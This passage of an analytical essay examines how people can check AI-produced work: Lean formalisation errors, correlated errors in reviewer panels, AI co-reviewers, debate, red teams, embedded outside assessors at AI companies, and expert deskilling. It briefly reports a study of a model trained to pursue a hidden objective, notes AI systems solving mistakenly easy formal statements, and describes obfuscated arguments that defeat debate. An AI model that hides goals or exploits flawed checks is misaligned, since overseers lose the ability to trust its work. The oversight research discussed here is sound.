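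Experts make mistakes on that smaller task too. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand. Their team included mathematicians from a range of fields who had experience with Lean, and they reviewed each statement in depth. They then had AI models audit the statements three times. In 11 of the 50, the audits found mistakes that the human review had missed.

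These statements were also comparatively easy to formalise. Browning and colleagues had graded 207 papers from 1 to 5 by how hard their theorems would be to formalise, and 36 of the 50 they chose were in the easiest grade. They formalised none of the 74 in the two hardest grades, partly because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions. Someone who formalises one of those theorems has to write the missing definitions first, and reviewers must check those definitions as well as the statement.

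In seven more of the papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as literally stated because it omitted an assumption. One theorem bounds a quantity above by a multiple of the logarithm of a number ℓ, without excluding ℓ = 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bound fails in that case because the quantity is greater than zero. Almost all these slips were trivial, and any specialist would know what was meant. Referees for a leading mathematics journal had either missed them or not thought them worth mentioning.

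Formal Conjectures, a public collection of mostly open problems written in Lean, shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. By 2 October it had 3,604 statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to misformalised ones. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although some may have needed several. For one of its tests, the research group Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 problems from this collection and had AI formalise the other 18. Those 18 formalisations passed Epoch's first review, but Epoch acknowledges that its staff are not Lean experts and may have missed errors.

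Misformalised open problems are especially risky when AI systems attempt them in bulk, because a system that cannot solve the intended problem may still solve the mistaken version if it is easy. Reviewers should therefore be most suspicious of surprisingly short formal proofs.

### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

Lean may also approve a different argument from the one in the paper. In a simple example from *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, ChatGPT produced a correct proof with the right factors. The kernel's approval showed that the theorem was true but did not validate the original proof.

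They found similar differences in OpenAI's September work on fluid flow. One lemma in the paper controls *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean version uses *m* + 5, which is weaker, and sums a different series to reach it. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the Lean proof gives no assurance that the paper's argument is right, and that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the paper is wrong.

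OpenAI describes the code as a formalisation of the paper's results, which does not imply that it follows the paper's steps. The theorem is still proved as long as the formal statement is right. But the Lean code may prove only a weaker version of a lemma in the paper, which matters to anyone who wants to reuse that lemma. The mismatch between code and paper also explains how OSVerify could find real mistakes in manuscripts whose conclusions held up.

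Bastounis and colleagues also argue from the theory of computation that no algorithm could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop. This argument concerns the worst case, so the Annals figures are a better guide to how often ordinary translations fail.

### Proofs that nobody has read

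Alpöge released the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Lean code with a short explanatory note. Reading the code at one line per second would take more than two years of full-time work. Mathematicians disagree about whether such code should count as a proof.

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised this objection to machine-checked proofs that programs work correctly. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because colleagues read it, discuss it, use it and find new proofs of it. They thought program proofs could not earn the same trust because the proofs were so long and tedious that nobody would read or discuss them.

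Their case depends partly on how well that social process finds errors, and its record is mixed. Voevodsky's false lemma went undetected for about seven years, and the Annals audits found gaps that referees had missed. When a theorem is precisely stated, a kernel check is now stronger evidence that it is true than a referee's approval.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede raise a different objection, which better error detection would not answer. They grant that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. But they argue that proofs are special because people can understand them and share their ideas, and because any reader can in principle check them without trusting anyone. An unreadable formal proof lacks both properties.

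Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not think he knows a result until he has studied the argument and convinced himself. In Goldman's terms, someone who accepts a theorem because Lean accepted it is assessing it indirectly. But Lean's approval is far better evidence than an author's reputation, because others can rerun the check and the part they have to trust is small. Friedman's complaint applies equally to published theorems that mathematicians use without reading the proofs.

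Miranda and the critics partly want different things from a proof. An engineer who needs to know whether an equation has a solution can use a certificate. A mathematician who wants to know why, or what to try next, needs ideas a person can grasp, and gets little from 17 million lines of code. The critics also have a narrower point about expert review. People who understand the subject are best able to notice that a formal statement is wrong, so somebody has to keep learning it even if no one reads the proofs.

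Some mathematicians also object that they cannot examine the systems. An advisory group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, and OpenAI declined. OpenAI released summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results with the October manuscripts, according to TechSpot. Reviewers can check a proof without these summaries, though they usually need them to check an experiment.

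### Fields without a proof checker

Miranda thinks that most of what people care about, even love, could in principle be written mathematically. Medicine and safety assessment are a long way from that. A Lean proof about a drug could show that a patient will benefit if certain assumptions hold, but the dispute would be over those assumptions. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about the sciences, where physicists have to ask whether an approximation applies and biologists have to ask whether the mechanism in a model is the one in the cell.

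OSVerify needs no formal language, so a hospital or a safety institute could build something similar for its own arguments. Its developers could train and test it on proofs whose correctness was already known, and they needed sound examples to set the threshold for false alarms. Other institutions may lack such examples. Hospitals have many past cases with confirmed diagnoses, but safety assessors have only a few past arguments about frontier models and seldom learn which were sound.

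Experts can also settle whether a proposed error in a proof is real by reasoning alone, usually within days. Outside mathematics, confirming an error often takes new data. For example, if a reviewer of a safety report suspects that the developer's test questions are easier than a real attacker's, someone would have to write harder questions and run the tests again to find out.

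## Panels, red teams and adversarial review

When no program can check an argument, an institution can still change who reviews it and how. Tao and others would keep experts as a check and improve the review process around them. Experts could sit on panels, work alongside AI reviewers, hear arguments from both sides, be paid for the errors they find, or work inside the company whose claims they judge. Each design depends on something that progress in AI may remove.

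### Pooling objections and counting votes

Suppose every reviewer catches 30% of flawed arguments, about the share of serious errors that reviewers found in the planted-error trials, and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. The table shows how panels of such reviewers would do if their mistakes were independent.

| Reviewers | Detection rate if one objection is enough | False alarm rate if one objection is enough | Detection rate if most must object | False alarm rate if most must object |
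|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 16% | 1% |
| 9 | 96% | 61% | 10% | 0.1% |

Majority voting makes reviewers worse at catching errors if each of them misses most errors. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that as the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if each voter is usually right, and almost certain to be wrong if each is usually wrong. A reviewer who catches 30% of flawed arguments is usually wrong about them, so a majority vote among many such independent reviewers would almost always miss the flaws. A journal that wants to catch errors should therefore follow up every objection instead of counting votes. Someone must then check which objections are valid, though confirming an error may be much easier than finding one.

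Real reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Let *r* be the correlation between two reviewers' errors, which is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes reveal nothing about the other's and 1 if they always make the same ones. If *n* reviewers each give a score whose error has variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*. The average of *m* independent scores has variance σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

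*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it.

| Correlation of errors | 3 reviewers are worth | 9 reviewers are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so asking all three was little better than asking one. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical correlation between human forecasters.

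### Panels of AI models

Nine models can review a paper for less than one referee would cost, so it matters whether their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 independent votes. When the same models chose the better of two AI-written answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth two.

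All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. Independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time when they all agreed. An editor with nine favourable AI reviews therefore has much weaker evidence than nine independent reviews would provide.

Using models from different developers did not solve the problem, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46. The panel never clearly beat its best member, and on one set of sentences it scored 6.5 points lower. Some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, and classifying sentences is very different from reviewing a paper, so the exact correlations may not carry over.

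Harder questions produced a similar result. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one. When several models were wrong about a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

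As AI models improve, their errors may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong. A panel of better models may still miss fewer errors in total, because each member misses fewer, but adding another model would do less to catch the errors that remain.

Human panels are more varied than panels of AI models. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth four to six independent votes on the same sentences, about twice as many as the nine models. People can lose this advantage by consulting the same AI system. Three referees whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1 independent votes, but if shared AI advice raises the correlation to 0.6, the figure falls to 1.4. Editors could protect referees' independence by collecting their reviews before showing them an AI review, but they cannot easily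 stop referees from using AI in private.

### People and AI as co-reviewers

A panel that mixes people and AI systems helps if the two notice different problems. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, recruited 45 scientists to compare human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms, some by the journals' own referees and some by three AI models. They judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper.

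| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human referee | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best referees but raised more significant points. About a quarter of their criticisms appeared in no referee's report, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The models also had weaknesses that the referees did not share, such as not knowing a subfield's conventions and losing track of material spread over several files.

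Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper, one from each of two reviewers. Two human referees made the same point in about 3% of pairs, and two AI reviewers did in about 21%. Some of this gap comes from review length, because the models could make at most five criticisms and the average referee made nearly nine. If two reviewers share a quarter of their points, about 6% of pairs match when each makes four points and 3% when each makes nine. Length could therefore explain a twofold difference, but not the six- or sevenfold difference they found.

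A human referee and an AI reviewer overlapped in about 5% of pairs, so replacing one referee with an AI would reduce variety only a little. Replacing all of them would reduce it much more. Three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper that 83% of the referees' criticisms addressed, but made the same criticism in only 46% of cases.

The study does not give a detection rate, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) instead planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best of 11 AI systems and settings, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all their comments pooled together caught 93. The best system caught about twice the share that human reviewers caught in the medical trials, though the papers and errors were different. Running the same model three times did not help, which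 suggests that pooling worked because the systems differed.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that it reported every measure and exclusion. If the 11 systems had missed errors independently, an error would have had about a one in 6,500 chance of being missed by all of them. Human reviewers are also poor at noticing missing information, so adding them to the panel might not help catch such omissions.

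Litvak did not measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and all 11 systems made 3,641. At five minutes per comment, an expert would need about four hours per paper to check GPT-5.5's comments and 30 hours to check all 11 systems' comments, although duplicates would reduce this. Reviewers in one *BMJ* trial spent less than two hours on a paper. Some comments that didn't match a planted error may have been right, because the original papers presumably had errors of their own.

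Kim and colleagues' limit of five criticisms is one way to control this burden, though it may also leave out criticisms that identify real errors. As arguments become harder, experts may no longer be able to check an AI reviewer's objections, so a mixed panel needs people who can still tell good objections from bad ones.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, an AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews were clearly labeled and included no score or recommendation. Each cost less than a dollar, and the system wrote them all within a day.

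In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, including finding technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to exaggerate minor problems and to contain technical errors. Among the reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 47% said the AI review had raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, 49% said it had missed points a person would probably have caught, and only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

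These are opinions, mostly from authors, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The 14% may mean that the AI reviews added little to what reviewers already knew, or that reviewers ignored good objections, as some editors did with Bohannon's fake cancer paper. Comparing the objections reviewers ignored with the errors found later would help distinguish these explanations.

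### Hearing the case on both sides

A reviewer who sees only the argument for a conclusion may never think of the argument against it. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment with 192 online participants, reading an AI model's arguments for both answers helped participants only on questions the model got wrong, and that benefit came from an unplanned analysis. Other results from the experiment suggest that the arguments made people more doubtful without making them better judges.

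Recchia and colleagues found that people who read both arguments moved less towards the model's answer, but found no clear evidence that the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who had not read the arguments and 75% for the model alone. The probabilities they gave for their answers were also less accurate.

Questioning the model sometimes exposed its errors. The researchers read 72 conversations in which the model's original answer was wrong but people ended up with the right one. In 20 of them, the model switched to supporting the correct answer. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both.

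In the researchers' main experiment, half of the 106 freelancers received a list of research questions that the model had written to help them check its answer. The list did not help. Participants who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists judged that only 39% of the questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Some participants explained that they became surer of a wrong answer because their research had found nothing against it, which is a poor reason when the searcher does not know where to look for contrary evidence.

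Both experiments used models from 2023 and participants without specialist knowledge. Recchia and colleagues note that expert judges might show less confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Their reanalysis of earlier work also weakens a more hopeful result. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone, and suggested that careful questioning had helped. But the reanalysis found that on factual questions, longer conversations went with fewer right answers. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern is no evidence that questioning produced the gain. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, which participants had no time to read in full and so could not answer from their own knowledge.

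Other researchers found that judges did better with a debate between AI systems than with a single AI adviser. But the adviser in those experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted it did badly. A more realistic adviser would choose its own answer and usually be right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using debate or a similar method had done better than judges advised by a leading model that chose its own answer.

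Debate works only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones in terms the judge can follow. Better AI helps both sides, so true answers lose this advantage if persuasive skill grows faster than the judge's ability to check arguments. The extreme case is an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that neither side can find.

### Red teams and paid error-hunters

A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or system before an enemy does. Unlike a referee, who has to reach a verdict, a red team succeeds only by finding something wrong. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages and had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Four teams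 are too few to estimate a detection rate, and they examined a system instead of an argument, but the result suggests that access matters as much as skill.

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, applies a similar idea to published research. It pays specialists to search papers for mistakes, and pays them more for serious ones. Its reports can show what kinds of error careful, paid reviewers find, but not what share of errors they find, because nobody knows how many each paper contained. Planting errors in some of the papers would let the programme measure that share.

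In the experiment with 192 participants, Recchia and colleagues also told half of them that they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system that imitated their questioning strategy became substantially more accurate. The offer made no significant difference to participants' accuracy. The bonus was small and depended on an outcome that participants could not observe, so the result is weak evidence about specialists who earn money for each confirmed error.

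Paying people to find errors becomes expensive when errors are rare. Suppose a specialist takes ten hours to check an argument and catches half of the flawed ones. If one argument in ten is flawed, the specialist needs 200 hours on average to find an error. If one in a hundred is flawed, it takes 2,000 hours, so the reward must be ten times as large to pay the same hourly rate. AI reviewers will also collect the rewards for easier errors, since GPT-5.5 cost about four cents per error caught in Litvak's test. People would be left with the errors that AI systems miss, which may be the hardest for people to find.

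### Assessors inside AI companies

A red team of outside experts cannot properly test a developer's safety argument if the evidence is secret. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of AI can go wrong and who are independent, which rules out owning shares in the company. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from what they publish.

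OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

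METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. It adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

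Outside experts cannot follow METR's reasoning from evidence to conclusion. In Goldman's terms, they have to judge the conclusion indirectly, by METR's independence, its track record and its openness about what is missing. METR's conclusion is better evidence than a developer's own assurance, but a second team of specialists cannot catch METR's mistakes by reading its report.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the assessors accepted that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But they disagreed with the company in thinking it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold. This one disagreement shows that the assessors were willing to contradict the company, but it does not show how many errors they would miss.

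Faster AI progress creates two problems for this design. If progress doubles in speed, an eleven-week assessment spans as much progress as about five months did before, so the report may describe models that the company has already replaced. The assessors also learn a great deal from interviewing staff, who may know less about how the company reached its results if AI systems do more of the research. This happened to Gusev and Bernal Neira when their agents produced more than they could read.

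### Auditing a sample

An institution that cannot review everything could have experts check a random sample. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose that experts do this for claims that AI reviewers have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. A field would let AI reviewers judge a kind of result only while audits showed them doing no worse than people, and would return to human review if they did worse.

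If experts check 300 random claims and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the accepted claims are wrong, provided they would have noticed every error. If they notice only 30% of errors, as reviewers did in the planted-error trials, that upper limit rises to about 3.3%. Sampling lets experts spend far longer on each claim than a referee can, but it does not make them competent to judge claims that exceed their knowledge.

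An audit also needs experts who agree on what counts as an error. In AI safety, even experienced researchers often disagree about which work is good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 AI-written research proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal individually, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preference between two proposals with the scores from the pair who had not been in that researcher's discussion.

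Baig and colleagues found that the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before the discussions, barely more than by chance, and 49% of the time afterwards. Among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, however, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it. These researchers' confidence was therefore a useful sign of which judgments their colleagues would share, though fewer than a fifth of the preferences after discussion were held that confidently.

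The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance.

The 77% figure measures agreement between experts on unusually clear cases, so it does not show how often they were right. If each researcher made mistakes independently, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time, and a flawless judge would match the reference answers only that often. If the researchers shared mistakes, they could be right much less often, and a model that had learned those mistakes could outscore a flawless judge. A test built on experts' preferences therefore works only while the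 experts judge better than the AI, and its scores cannot show when they no longer do.

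## Whether experts who rely on AI lose the skill to check it

Panels, embedded assessors and audits all need people who can still judge the work, but those people learned their fields by doing tasks that AI systems increasingly do for them. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. It argued that designers automate what they can and leave people the tasks they could not automate. People then have to take over when something goes wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation, but they no longer do the routine work that kept them skilled.

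Bainbridge argued that automation also weakens the ability to check, because people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they come to understand a process only by working with it and seeing the results. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check each decision and can only judge whether it looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Early automated plants had a temporary advantage because their monitors were former manual operators, who were "riding on their skills". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three industries, concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain.

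The World Economic Forum article *The oversight paradox* makes the same argument about AI. For example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any may stop noticing when a clause is missing. The article gives figures for AI's progress and for over-reliance, but none for loss of skill.

A field could lose the ability to check AI if its experts lose their skills, its trainees fail to acquire them, or too few people enter it.

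### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Because a trial at the centres used the software only on certain dates, they still did many examinations without it.

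In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined with the software off. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

More than the software changed between the two periods the study compared. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They examined 795 patients in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those examined with AI. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, which might be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones.

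Another doubt is that even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. Either their skill had fallen by more than the software could make up for, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suspect a loss of skill, and suggest that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the unaided doctors in them had got worse. But they called the study "hypothesis-generating" in an exchange of letters, published under the same title, with van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

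Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have searched less carefully because they had become used to the software's help. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they used AI. A lapse in attention should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

In a later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the patients in whom a doctor found a polyp that looked at least 5 millimetres wide, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

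| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors seemed to keep some of their gain, but it almost vanished once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Apparently they had neither learned from the AI nor lost skill to it. The experienced doctors' result is less reassuring than it looks, because its margin of error allows a fall of about five points. The Norwegian doctors had also stopped using the AI completely, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if AI lowers unaided performance only while doctors are in the habit of using it.

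A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Performance in the other rooms did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, suggests that AI can teach doctors who are already proficient. It also notes that the researchers included developers of the software. Some doctors would probably have improved without AI.

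### Pilots who noticed a fault and did not trace it

Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours in a simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, although only two ever practised with all the aids off.

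Pilots did much worse when they navigated without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted altitude. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more errors, so closely following what the automation does may help to preserve the skill, though a correlation in such a small group is weak evidence.

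The researchers also disabled the system that normally warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. In almost every case, the pilot said something was wrong. But when an altimeter gave false readings, five pilots did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude, as did seven others. Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest.

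A referee who notices something odd in a proof but reads on makes a similar mistake. The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the errors. However, Casner and colleagues cite a 1971 experiment with a similar result. After four months without flying, pilots had kept their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and recognise abnormal situations. Expert review depends much more on recall and recognition than on hand-eye skills.

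### Programmers learning something new

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people acquire a skill when AI helps them with the work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Without AI, everyone then took a quiz on finding bugs, reading code and understanding how the library works. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills because people need them to supervise AI-written code.

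The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The programmers without AI made more errors during the task, and Shen and Tamkin think this group learned by fixing them.

Some people who used AI still learned a good deal. Four people left all the coding to the assistant, finished fastest and scored 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts, wrote the code themselves and scored 65%. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

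The researchers told participants to work as fast as they could and quizzed them right after the tasks. Anthropic, which supported the research, acknowledges that the quiz may not predict long-term skill. More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the study was not limited to beginners. Experienced reviewers also have to learn new methods in their field, and they may learn them less well if AI does the work.

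A school experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), cited in *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), is relevant to how AI might train future experts. Nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students practised mathematics, some with GPT-4. Those who used an ordinary chat version did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse when they later had to work alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The students were teenagers, and years of professional training may work differently.

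### Fewer people entering the field

Trainees usually learn on the routine work that AI does best. If employers stop paying people to do that work, a field may later have too few reviewers, even if AI harms nobody's skills. There are some early signs of this in programming. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-written code, describes a coding school whose cofounder said the business was no longer viable because of AI's effect on entry-level jobs. Another school, Epicodus, lost more than 75% of its enrolment in a year but did not publicly blame AI. The review also warns against blaming AI for every closure, since one large education company went bankrupt mainly because of its debts.

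*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption are far more useful for studying how people use the skills they have than whether they form new ones. A shortage of new skill could therefore go unnoticed for years. In a hypothetical profession, reviewers who trained before AI catch 40% of errors, those who train with it catch 20%, and one-thirtieth of reviewers retire and are replaced each year. The average detection rate would fall only to about 37% after five years, a change few studies could detect, but it would fall to 30% after 15 years and 20% after 30.

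The Polish endoscopists and the airline pilots had all learned to do their work by hand, like Bainbridge's former manual operators. Studies of them therefore cannot show how well people who trained with AI from the start would check its work.

### Doing the work and reviewing it

Experts who lose the skill to do a task may still be able to review it. Leike's case for expert review relies on this difference, as when spectators judge a match they could not play in. In colonoscopy, the difference helps doctors catch only some of the software's mistakes. If the software marks a harmless fold of the bowel, the doctor has to judge only that spot. If it misses an adenoma, the doctor can catch the mistake only by searching the whole bowel, which is the original task.

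Someone who no longer writes proofs may still be able to confirm that a line is wrong, especially if an AI reviewer has pointed to it. To notice that a proof has left out a case, a reviewer needs a good idea of what a complete proof would contain. In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all omissions, so a loss of skill may most affect people's ability to catch the errors they are most needed for.

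Researchers have mostly measured how well people do a task themselves, rather than how well they check an AI's work. The colonoscopy studies counted what doctors found unaided. The tests of pilots with failed instruments came closer to measuring review, because the pilots had to decide whether to believe a reading. The programmers' quiz tested skills that reviewers use, but nobody asked the programmers to review an AI's code. None of these studies compared how many of an AI system's errors people caught before and after a long period of relying on it.

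A hospital could measure whether its doctors lose the skill to check AI by having them diagnose some cases alone each year and review AI diagnoses of others, some with planted errors. If their unaided accuracy fell but they caught errors and raised false alarms at the same rates as before, they would have kept the skill of reviewing while losing some of their skill at diagnosing.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

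People have given up many skills, such as long division by hand, without obvious harm. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that the Polish study may show "skill reallocation". When AI helps doctors spot adenomas, the doctors may pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. The authors think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before. But advanced adenomas are rare, so the study could easily have missed a change, and it did not record what the doctors paid attention to.

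The gains from relying on AI can also be large. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of almost 106,000 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI also cut the number of scan readings by 44%, which gave the radiologists less practice. A health service might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill in return for these gains, though the trial did not measure whether the radiologists lost any.

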